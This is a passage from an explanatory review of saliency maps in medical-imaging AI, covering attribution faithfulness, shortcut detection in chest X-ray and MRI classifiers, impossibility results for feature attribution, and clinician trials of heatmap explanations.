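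Accuracy alone would not have shown most of this. A language model that received only the questions scored 55.3%, higher than both Mistral and LLaVA-Med. On a subset where every finding was present, it scored 91.8%, higher than the three vision-language models that used the image.

A saliency map can pass a faithfulness test even when the model barely uses the image. LLaVA-RAD gives the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, yet it was the only model in Sadanandan and Behzadan's main comparison whose attention correlated positively with the effects of covering patches, at 0.137. Rank correlation depends only on the order of these effects, so it can be positive when all of them are tiny. *PSF-Med* (2026) found that a model can give consistent answers to reworded questions by relying on the text and not the image, so consistency doesn't show that the model uses the image either.

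### Comparing pixels with words

Saliency on the film and on the text can't simply be added up to report, say, that the film contributed 60%. One simple reason is that the units differ. A pixel's gradient is the change in the class score per unit of brightness, while a word's gradient is the change per unit of its embedding. Rescaling the pixels from 0–255 to 0–1 and adjusting the first layer to match leaves the predictions and the word gradients unchanged but makes every pixel gradient 255 times as large. Comparing gradients between MRI sequences can raise the same problem if their intensities are on different scales.

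Attention weights have no units, but they depend on the number of tokens. If a model cuts a film into 196 patches and the complaint has 40 words, spreading attention evenly across them gives the film 83% of the total. Zhou and colleagues raise a related concern that, in an earlier model that joins all its inputs into one sequence, the input with the most tokens may have too much influence on the diagnosis itself.

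Shapley values and integrated gradients express pixels and words in the same unit, the change in the model's output. *MM-SHAP* (2022) uses Shapley values to calculate the text's share as

T-SHAP = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

where Φ_T is the sum of the absolute values for all words, and Φ_I is the same sum for all image patches. The measure doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct, which is an advantage over removal tests based on accuracy. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) extended it to models that generate text.

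The result still depends on how the program divides the image. Suppose the text contributes 1, one half of the film contributes 2 and the other half contributes −1.5, and the model simply adds them up. If each half is a patch, the film's total is 3.5, ignoring signs, and the text's share is 22%. If the whole film is one patch, its contributions partly cancel to 0.5 and the text's share rises to 67%, although the model hasn't changed. *MM-SHAP* adjusts the number of patches to the length of the text, which makes comparisons more even but doesn't determine which division is right. It also replaces hidden words with a mask token and hidden patches with zeros, and one of these may disturb the model more than the other.

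A single percentage also can't represent evidence that arises only from the combination of film and text. For one word and one image region, the interaction is

f(both) − f(word alone) − f(region alone) + f(neither)

For the table of four runs, with the text as the word and the film as the region, this gives 0 if only the text matters, −1 if either input is enough and 1 if both are needed. Shapley values are the same in the last two cases. *MultiSHAP* (2025) estimates interactions between individual words and image regions and displays them as a heatmap for each word. One of its test sets consists of facial photographs of patients with rare genetic syndromes. For a question about the left lung, such a map could show whether the word "left" changes how the model uses each side of the film. GLoRIA's attention maps failed to show this.

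## Can a map reveal that a model relies on a shortcut?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Developers often look for shortcuts with saliency maps, because a bright patch outside the body is easy to notice. This has worked in some well-known cases, but the researchers in those cases also had evidence that did not depend on a map.

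### Markers, arrows and corners

The heatmaps that marked the metal token came from the hospital-recognition network. To find out whether pneumonia networks use the hospital as a clue, Zech and colleagues varied how useful the clue was. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Overall, 5% of the patients in each set had pneumonia, and only the split between the hospitals differed. They trained a network on each set and tested it on new films from the same two hospitals and from a third hospital system, in Indiana:

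| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates at the two hospitals were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. When the rates were unequal, the networks did better at the two hospitals but worse in Indiana, where the hospital clue was useless. Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the gain at the two hospitals is clear. The experiment shows, without using a map, that these networks relied on which hospital a film came from.

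Zech and colleagues also found that another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency department films without error. The emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer, and the archive stored their films with inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers noticed these differences only when they looked through the films. Pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a pneumonia network could have used these differences as a shortcut.

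Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee investigated models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they first found that the models did worse on new datasets, which suggested a shortcut. They then computed saliency maps. Some marked the lungs, but others marked text, arrows or the corners of the image. Finally, they altered the images by hand and with generative models. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where they worked, reported that the models relied on text markers and the patient's position instead of signs of disease. The maps helped show where the shortcuts might be, while the drop in performance and the altered images provided independent evidence of them.

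### Saliency outside the brain or the tumour

Sometimes a suspicious map is the only evidence of a shortcut. Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026), in *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, trained seven kinds of convolutional network to distinguish brain scans of 101 patients with schizophrenia from those of 91 healthy people. The AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.85, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the networks. The Grad-CAM maps differed much more, and four of the seven networks failed the criterion that at most 50% of the saliency fall outside the brain. Jelitzki and colleagues suggest that implausible maps may indicate that a network has memorised its dataset.

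A network could perhaps classify these scans from the area outside the brain if patients moved more in the scanner, or if the four research sites scanned different proportions of patients. But the 50% limit doesn't account for how much saliency would fall outside the brain by chance. If the brain fills 30% of the volume, a map with evenly spread saliency puts 70% outside and exceeds the limit. Grad-CAM's grid is also coarse, and in networks without a pooling head its averaging can put saliency in the wrong place. The results rest on Grad-CAM alone, although blanking out everything except the brain and rerunning the networks would show more directly whether they need the surroundings.

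A model may rely on a shortcut even if its saliency map highlights areas inside the brain, because differences between scanners can also affect how brain tissue looks in the image. Jelitzki and colleagues kept two networks with plausible maps and, for each, found the 1% of voxels where saliency differed most between patients and healthy people. The two sets of voxels did not overlap.

Normal anatomy can act as a shortcut in the widely used set of brain tumour scans on which Akter and colleagues tested Grad-CAM. They cite a 2022 study by Wallis and Buvat, which showed that a classifier can predict a tumour's type from information outside the tumour, including the surrounding anatomy and how somebody chose a representative slice. For example, pituitary tumours grow at the base of the brain, so a slice chosen to show one also shows the structures around it. A network could classify the tumour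 by recognising those structures.

Akter and colleagues' results for pituitary tumours are consistent with this. After the usual training, their network classified 94.9% of these slices correctly, but the brightest point of the map lay inside the tumour in only 7.1%. Removing the most salient pixels still lowered the probability quickly, with a deletion area of 0.07, compared with 0.36 for all tumour types (lower is better). The maps may therefore have correctly marked evidence outside the tumour. But pituitary tumours are often small, so the brightest point could easily miss them by chance, and the probability might have fallen just as fast if pixels had been removed at random. Akter and colleagues do not claim to know what the network used. Covering the tumour and checking whether the prediction stays the same would be more informative.

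### Looking for a shortcut that researchers planted

Researchers can test how well maps reveal a shortcut by planting one in the training data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays labelled for arthritis, and photographs of dogs. They marked the images of one class, such as children before puberty, with a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background.

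They confirmed that the networks had learned the shortcut by adding the mark to images without it that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these switched to the marked class, the network counted as relying on the shortcut. If fewer than 10% switched for every mark and class, it counted as clean. They then compared maps using SSIM, the similarity index from the randomisation tests. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

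| Similarity between | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map of a tagged film, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network's map of a tagged film, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and clean networks' maps of an untagged film | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

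Someone who knows about the tag and looks at tagged films can see the tag on the maps. But the maps also partly resemble the tag even when the network doesn't rely on it. On the knee X-rays, SmoothGrad scored 0.49 for the shortcut network and 0.48 for the clean one, so a bright tag on the map was almost no evidence that the network relied on it.

The last row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and sees only films without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this engineer. Three of the methods gave fairly different maps for the two networks, but the engineer has only one network and can't make that comparison. Arun and colleagues also found that maps from separately trained networks often differ this much anyway. No faithful map can mark a tag on a film that doesn't have one, so the failure is due as much to the engineer's choice of films as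 to the saliency method. Adebayo and colleagues advise using films that contain the suspected mark and computing the map for the class associated with it.

All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. They warned one group about possible shortcuts. When the classifier relied on a shortcut, SmoothGrad maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject it. The median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among people who also saw the maps, with or without the warning.

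The median fell to 2 only for people who had received the warning and used TCAV. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, so someone has to suspect the tag before TCAV can test for it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply from the same year, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about unknown shortcuts. It uses information theory to measure how well explanations distinguish networks with a shortcut from those without one. It found that explanations often contain substantial information about the shortcut, but often in a form that people cannot see. A program might therefore detect a shortcut from maps that look normal to an engineer.

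*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) also reported better results, in a test on chest films. The researchers took films from CheXpert and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction to between 20% and 100% of those positive for an enlarged heart. They then trained networks to detect the condition. The test films contained the same shortcut at the same rate. The AUC rose as the shortcut became more common and almost reached 1 when every positive film had it, so accuracy on such test data does not reveal that a model relies on the shortcut.

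Their main score is the share of the shortcut's pixels that are among the 10% most salient pixels, so a random map would score about 0.1. Of the five methods they applied to a ResNet-50, SHAP did best. It found the small tag very well but had trouble with the bright lines. They attribute this to SHAP's superpixels, which can easily cover a small tag. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did poorly. Attri-Net, a classifier that generates a map for each disease and bases its prediction on these maps, gave the most balanced results. In the examples they show, it was the only method that marked the bright lines clearly.

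Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding shortcuts. However, their score requires knowing where the shortcut is, and they leave tests with human users for future work. They also criticize guided backpropagation for scoring about the same on networks trained with and without the shortcut, because they say the ideal score for networks trained without it is zero. This criticism is questionable because they included only images on which adding the shortcut reversed the prediction. The shortcut affected the output on those images, so a faithful map should mark it however the network was trained.

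### Shortcuts that affect the whole film

Many real shortcuts, unlike a tag, are not confined to one part of the image. Radiographers take chest X-rays either from back to front or, often when a patient is too ill to stand, from front to back. The direction changes how the heart, shoulders and lungs look. If most pneumonia X-rays in the training data were taken from one direction, a network can learn to recognise the direction instead of the disease.

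Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, built such a dataset. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia films came from one view, and in the test data they came mostly from the other. A ResNet-18 had a test AUC of 0.20, far worse than guessing, compared with 0.76 when view and disease were unrelated. This shows that the network ranked the films largely by view. Viviano and colleagues also created a similar link between enlarged hearts and two hospitals' film collections, which lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.70.

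They then tried to cure the networks by training them to ignore everything outside a given region. For pneumonia, the region was the radiologists' boxes. For the enlarged heart, it was a circle that excluded the edges of the film. One method simply shuffled the pixels outside the region during training. Another, ActDiff, showed the network both the intact and the shuffled film and penalised differences between its internal values for the two. GradMask penalised gradients outside the region. The IoU in this table compares integrated gradients maps with the region:

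| Training | View: AUC | View: IoU | Hospital: AUC | Hospital: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled surroundings | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

On the view task, ActDiff had the worst maps, so a developer who chose a network by its maps would have rejected the one with the highest AUC. GradMask's maps were among the best, but its AUC was no better than guessing. On the hospital task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the maps and the AUC, though the AUC gains were small compared with the variation between training runs.

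The link between better maps and better accuracy was clearer on artificial images in which the shortcut was a small box away from the relevant shapes. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor performance on new data may not always be confined to one part of the image. If a network recognises the X-ray view from the lung itself, even a faithful map would highlight the lung and so would not reveal the shortcut. The study used small samples and large differences between training and test data, so the link between maps and accuracy may be stronger in other settings.

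### The same score for different models

There is also a mathematical reason to expect failures. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a simple question about a watermark on an X-ray: does the model's output change if the watermark's pixels change slightly? They prove that some saliency scores cannot answer this reliably under four conditions:

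- The method is complete: its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the model merely adds up separate functions of each pixel, a pixel's score depends only on its own function.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of small changes in question. A black baseline usually does.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. Whatever a model does near the film, the class must also contain models that do the same there but bend differently further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

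Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. Suppose a user applies some rule to their scores to decide whether a model is sensitive to a pixel. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of detecting a sensitive model, and its specificity is its chance of clearing an insensitive one, each taken for the worst case in the class. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss already reaches 1, with 0.5 for each.

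Four models that use a single pixel show why. The pixel's brightness x runs from 0 to 2 and is 1 on the film, and the baseline is 0. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0):

| Model f(x) | f(0) | f(1) | Score | Does the output change near x = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| \|2x − 1\| | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

The first two models have the same score, so any rule that uses only the score must treat them alike. If the rule calls a model with score 1 sensitive with probability h, it correctly calls the second model sensitive with probability h and the first not sensitive with probability 1 − h. These two probabilities add up to 1, so the worst-case sum over all models can't exceed 1. The general proof constructs a pair of models with the same score for any two kinds of behaviour near the film.

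The scores can still be meaningful despite the theorem. In this example, the score correctly gives the change in output when the pixel goes from black to its present brightness, though not the effect of a small change. When pixels or words interact, the score may not match the effect of removing one of them. Integrated gradients gives each of two mentions of a diagnosis a score of 0.5, although deleting either one leaves the output unchanged.

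The theorem also concerns the worst case, and the methods might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ten trained networks on each of eight datasets, five of numerical tables and three of small images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. None of the images were medical, and the tests changed single pixels, whereas a real watermark covers many.

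The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can be used to answer the question if the changes are small enough. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM or attention maps either, but that doesn't make them reliable.

A user can also skip the scores and query the model directly. Suppose the pixel may change by up to δ, the user cares about changes in output of at least ε, and the output can't change faster than L per unit of brightness. The user tries n random values of the pixel and calls the model sensitive if the output ever moves by more than ε. This never accuses an insensitive model, and its sensitivity is at least

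1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and for ten watermark pixels Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000. That figure covers every possible combination of changes to the ten pixels. Testing only what happens when the watermark disappears takes two runs of the model, one with the watermark and one without.

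When two features are closely enough correlated, equally accurate models can rely mainly on either one. For example, the metal token and the grey tone of the film may both identify the hospital. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. If a hospital retrains its classifier, a map that showed no shortcut in the old version is therefore no assurance about the new one.

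### A useful feature that cannot predict the disease

Even a perfectly faithful map may not show whether a feature is a shortcut. Let x₁ be the brightness of a patch of lung, which depends on both the disease and the exposure of the film, and let x₂ be the brightness of a corner outside the body, which depends only on the exposure:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The best classifier computes x₁ − x₂, which removes the exposure and leaves the signal. Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor. With a signal of 1 and an exposure of 2, x₁ is 3, x₂ is 2 and the output is 1. The gradient is (1, −1), so input times gradient gives (3, −2). Integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion give the same scores with a baseline of zero.

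These scores are right, since the classifier uses the corner and setting x₂ to zero would raise the output from 1 to 3. But x₂ by itself contains no information about the disease, so a classifier that saw only the corner could do no better than chance. A radiologist who saw the corner highlighted might suspect a shortcut and ask the developers to crop the corner out, which would make the classifier worse.

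The same classifier could also be using a real shortcut. Suppose the sicker patients in the training data came from a hospital whose films have darker corners. Subtracting x₂ would then raise the score for films from that hospital. For a film with the values 3 and 2, the map would still be (3, −2), because it depends only on the classifier and the film. The two cases differ in how the corner relates to the disease across many films, which a map of one film can't show.

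Altering the corner of the film shows that the classifier uses it, but doesn't show whether it is a shortcut either. Developers also need to check whether the corner alone predicts the diagnosis, for example by training a second classifier on it. If it does, and the disease can't affect that part of the film, the corner is a shortcut. If the corner alone doesn't predict the diagnosis, the classifier may be using it legitimately to correct for exposure.

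### Testing reliance directly

The simplest intervention is to remove the suspected feature, preferably by filling it in from its surroundings, and measure how much the class score changes. The fill itself may disturb the classifier, so a test of a marker or watermark needs the same control that the mammography audit used for lesions, which was to also fill in other areas of the same shape.

Removing the feature can fail to reveal a shortcut if the same clue appears elsewhere in the film, as traces of the hospital do across an NIH film. Adding the feature to films that lack it avoids part of this problem. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish which networks relied on the planted marks. A developer could do the same by copying one hospital's token onto another hospital's films and counting how many diagnoses change.

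Adding a suspected shortcut to the input can also test a text classifier. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) examined a classifier that sorts chest X-ray reports into those with and without findings. Its method, which analyses embeddings instead of highlighting words, suggested that the classifier treated the phrase "chest examination" as evidence of a normal X-ray. Adding the phrase to every report, which doesn't change the correct label, raised the share of normal reports classified correctly by 2.1% and lowered the share of abnormal ones by 2.2%. The average effect is small, but the classifier also gave the label "no finding" to a sentence stating that the examination had found signs of disease.

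When nobody knows what to look for, a generative model can suggest possible shortcuts. It changes an X-ray until the classifier's prediction switches, and a person then compares the two versions. If arrows or text appear when the prediction switches to COVID-19, the classifier probably responds to them. These counterfactual images can also show changes that a heatmap can't, such as a different posture or overall contrast, which have no single location. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) uses them to find and remove shortcuts that arise when one class is rare. But the generator may change several features at once, or fail to reproduce the one that matters, so researchers still need to edit the suspected feature separately.

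Developers can also measure accuracy on films where the shortcut can't help. Zech and colleagues' network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled films, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai films and 0.733 on NIH films. Knowing the hospital doesn't help a network rank films that all come from the same one. Networks trained on a single hospital scored 0.802 on Mount Sinai films and 0.750 on NIH films, so training on both hardly improved the detection of pneumonia, and most of the apparent gain came from telling the hospitals apart.

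This approach needs a record of which films contain the shortcut, and enough films without it. Films without the shortcut may also be harder to diagnose. In the NIH collection, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest tube, which treats the condition, and a classifier may learn to detect the tube. Its accuracy would then fall on films without a tube. But accuracy might also fall because the untreated cases include smaller collapses that are hard for anyone to see. Editing the tube out of the films that show one would help separate the two explanations, since the collapse would stay the same size.

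## Do saliency maps warn of wrong predictions or help clinicians?

Finding out that a classifier relies on a shortcut requires many films and some image editing. A radiologist on duty has only one film, on which the classifier has flagged a nodule, and wants to know whether that flag is wrong. Hospitals show heatmaps beside predictions partly in the hope that readers will notice when the classifier has relied on the wrong part of the image. This works only if heatmaps for wrong predictions look different from those for correct ones and clinicians act on the difference.

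### Three sites and 303,768 decisions

Chapagai and colleagues looked for such a difference in a study published in November 2026. They trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on NIH ChestX-ray14 and tested both on 21,834 other films from the same collection, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each pairing of a film with a finding. Software extracted the NIH labels from the reports, while panels of three to five radiologists labelled the Stanford and Hanoi films.

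Both networks still ranked films well at the new hospitals, but the thresholds set at the NIH did not transfer. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 flagged 0.8% of the films with oedema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42.4% at the NIH, although its AUC for oedema was 0.83. Each network made a different mix of errors at each site, and a warning about individual predictions would be most useful when errors change like this.

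To turn each map into a number, the researchers computed its anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the saliency inside the chest region) / (share of the film that the chest region covers)

Software outlines the chest region from the lungs and heart. E is the share of saliency inside that region divided by the share of the film the region covers, so a map with evenly spread saliency has an E of 1. If the region covers 55% of the film and holds 88% of the saliency, E is 1.6, and the highest possible value is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Dividing by the region's share of the film corrects for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. Otherwise, a film with wide margins would score lower for the same behaviour.

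Enrichment is a lenient measure of plausibility because it ignores where in the chest the saliency lies. A stricter measure is whether the brightest point of the map lies inside the radiologists' outline. For 520 findings from the CheXlocalize benchmark, the Grad-CAM maps met this test in 57.5% of cases for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer, while the benchmark's other radiologists hit the outline in 88.8%. The rate depended heavily on the finding. DenseNet-121's maps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the NIH but only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening in Hanoi.

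### Confidence detects errors better than the map

Chapagai and colleagues rated each possible warning signal by its AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal has an AUC of 0.5. They compared enrichment with the network's confidence, measured as the distance between the class score and the threshold.

They also built a combined detector from this distance and the agreement between the predictions for a film and for its mirror image. They fitted it on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment, and applied it unchanged elsewhere:

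| AUC for telling correct flags from wrong ones | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121: confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet-121: enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| DenseNet-121: change when enrichment joins the detector | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| Transformer: enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Transformer: change when enrichment joins the detector | 0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

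Confidence was a modest signal of wrong predictions at all three sites and for both networks. Enrichment added almost nothing, and the 95% confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence would lower that rate to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment would lower it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting flags by enrichment slightly raised the false-alarm rate, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

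### Why a false alarm has a normal-looking map

DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM map shows how much each part of the film contributes to the class score, so a confident false alarm needs strong evidence somewhere on the film, usually in the chest. An old scar, or a rib crossing a blood vessel, might activate the same channels as a nodule and produce a similar compact bright patch over the lung. Enrichment could expose an error only if the evidence came largely from outside the chest, and fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags had an enrichment below 1.

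The transformer's maps are not tied to the class score in this way. Its Grad-CAM maps were also much less concentrated, so Chapagai and colleagues relied mainly on LIME and SHAP for this network. Enrichment computed from LIME and SHAP scored between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site, close to chance, so Grad-CAM's arithmetic alone doesn't explain the failure.

Faulty labels may explain part of the NIH result. Some of the supposed false alarms there are probably real findings that the labelling software missed, so their maps should look like those of correct predictions. But enrichment did no better at Stanford, where radiologists had agreed on the labels.

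### The same map feature with opposite meanings

For DenseNet-121, the relation between enrichment and correctness reversed between hospitals. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat enrichment as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often correct, so the NIH detector performed worse there. LIME and SHAP shifted in the same direction, so the reversal is not specific to Grad-CAM.

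Much of it probably reflects which findings the network flagged at each hospital. Suppose, with invented numbers, that maps for enlarged hearts always have an enrichment of 1.7 and maps for pleural thickening always 1.4, whether the flag is right or wrong. If 30% of the heart flags and 50% of the thickening flags are right at one hospital, high enrichment there suggests a wrong flag. If 60% and 20% are right at another, it suggests a correct one. The real data fit this account, because within single findings, DenseNet-121's enrichment distinguished right from wrong flags at close to chance level at both the NIH and Hanoi, with median AUCs of 0.51 and 0.53.

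Refitting the detector on local films corrected the sign in Hanoi but still did not reliably improve the flags. The estimated gain was 0.009, with a confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.024.

After local refitting, adding enrichment did help detect findings that the networks had missed. It raised the AUC for this task by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. Missed findings had more concentrated maps than correct negatives, probably because many showed real evidence in the chest but scored just below the threshold. To use this signal, a hospital would first have to label its own films. Chapagai and colleagues think those labels would be better used to reset the thresholds, which would catch many of these near misses directly.

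The study reduced each map to a single number, so another property, such as disagreement between saliency methods, might work better. It didn't test saliency methods designed for transformers, and it computed LIME and SHAP on at most 500 films per site. The analyses with local refitting were exploratory. No radiologist looked at the maps, and a trained reader may notice things that enrichment doesn't measure.

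### Heatmaps beside a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a randomised trial, published in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease, using the history, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Each participant was to assess two cases without AI, then three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half also saw a heatmap with each prediction.

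Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give an example of the bias: one model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that level in percentage points:

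| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmap improved clinicians' accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point improvement would leave them about four points less accurate than with no AI.

This result is more troubling than a failure with plausible maps would have been, because these maps did show something odd and most participants apparently didn't take it as a warning. One reason, Jabbour suggests, is that a clinician has to understand what the explanation means. A bright patch over the bones doesn't show that the model is estimating the patient's age. The participants also weren't radiologists, who might be quicker to find such a patch suspicious.

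### Boxes, prototypes and quick agreement

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises several trials, including a 2024 trial by Prinster and colleagues that compared two kinds of explanation. The 220 participants, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

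When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct in 92.8% of cases, and those who saw a typical film in 85.3%. When it was wrong, they were correct in 23.6% and 26.1% of cases, a difference that could easily be chance. Boxes also led physicians to agree with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", which means relying on advice without verifying it. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful physicians said the advice was, so they may not have noticed the explanation's influence.

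The trial had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether adding boxes helped. Because radiologists drew the boxes by hand, the results show how physicians respond to a marked region, but not whether a computed saliency map would have marked the right one.

*Fool Me Once?*, a 2024 study of visual and textual explanations, reports that explanations helped when the explanation and the AI's advice were both correct or both wrong. When the advice was wrong but the explanation contained correct information, the explanation misled people into agreeing with the advice. A saliency map that marks a real abnormality under the wrong diagnosis could do the same.

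### What the other trials add

Most studies that show explanations to clinicians are small. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 of them, with a median of ten clinicians, and rated about 60% at high risk of bias. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two of these found a benefit, both with displays designed to do this, and two found harm. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had chosen because they were wrong.

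The review also counts 23 of 34 studies as showing that explanations improved diagnostic decisions, but in some of them the improvement came from the AI itself. In one of the larger studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. Nearly all of the gain came from the prediction, and the further increase with the map was not statistically significant.

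*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much more favourable result for Grad-CAM. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, and with the maps their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they always read each image without the map first, so the second reading would probably have been faster and somewhat more accurate anyway. The study also did not separate the effect of the map from the effect of the AI's prediction.

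One study, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, provides weak evidence that explanations can help with errors. Participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Wrong AI predictions lowered their confidence by an average of 0.154 when they also saw explanations, compared with 0.056 when they saw only the prediction. Correct predictions also raised their confidence more with explanations (0.409) than without (0.296). Useful explanations should produce this pattern, but the standard errors were large.

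Saliency maps may have no effect in ordinary practice. Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that tested explanations in live clinical work. In that study, 45 emergency physicians saw an accurate model's predictions with Grad-CAM maps and didn't change their diagnoses.

### What clinicians prefer

Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, asked 47 neurosurgeons to rate five displays. All of them accompanied the same still image from pituitary surgery, on which an AI had outlined important structures. These are the average satisfaction scores out of 5:

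| Display | Score |
|---|---|
| Map of the AI's certainty at each point | 4.18 |
| Certainty for each structure, as a percentage | 4.08 |
| Similarity of the scene to the training images | 3.80 |
| The most similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 |

The surgeons also ranked the displays, and the saliency map did not rank significantly higher than the outlines with no explanation. One surgeon complained that a saliency map showed which areas the AI focused on but not whether it was confident. Another pointed out that it highlighted the obvious structures rather than the borders between them, where surgery is most dangerous. The displays were mock-ups with invented values, and the survey didn't measure accuracy, so it shows only which concept the surgeons liked. Still, their preference for seeing the AI's certainty is consistent with the three-hospital study, in which confidence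 was the better warning of wrong predictions.

Radiologists in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* were more positive. They described heatmaps and confidence levels as the most essential features, and one cared mainly about the heatmap. They valued heatmaps for showing where the AI suspected an abnormality. For that purpose, a map has to localise well but doesn't need to be faithful. A detector that draws a box around each suspected lesion might serve them better.

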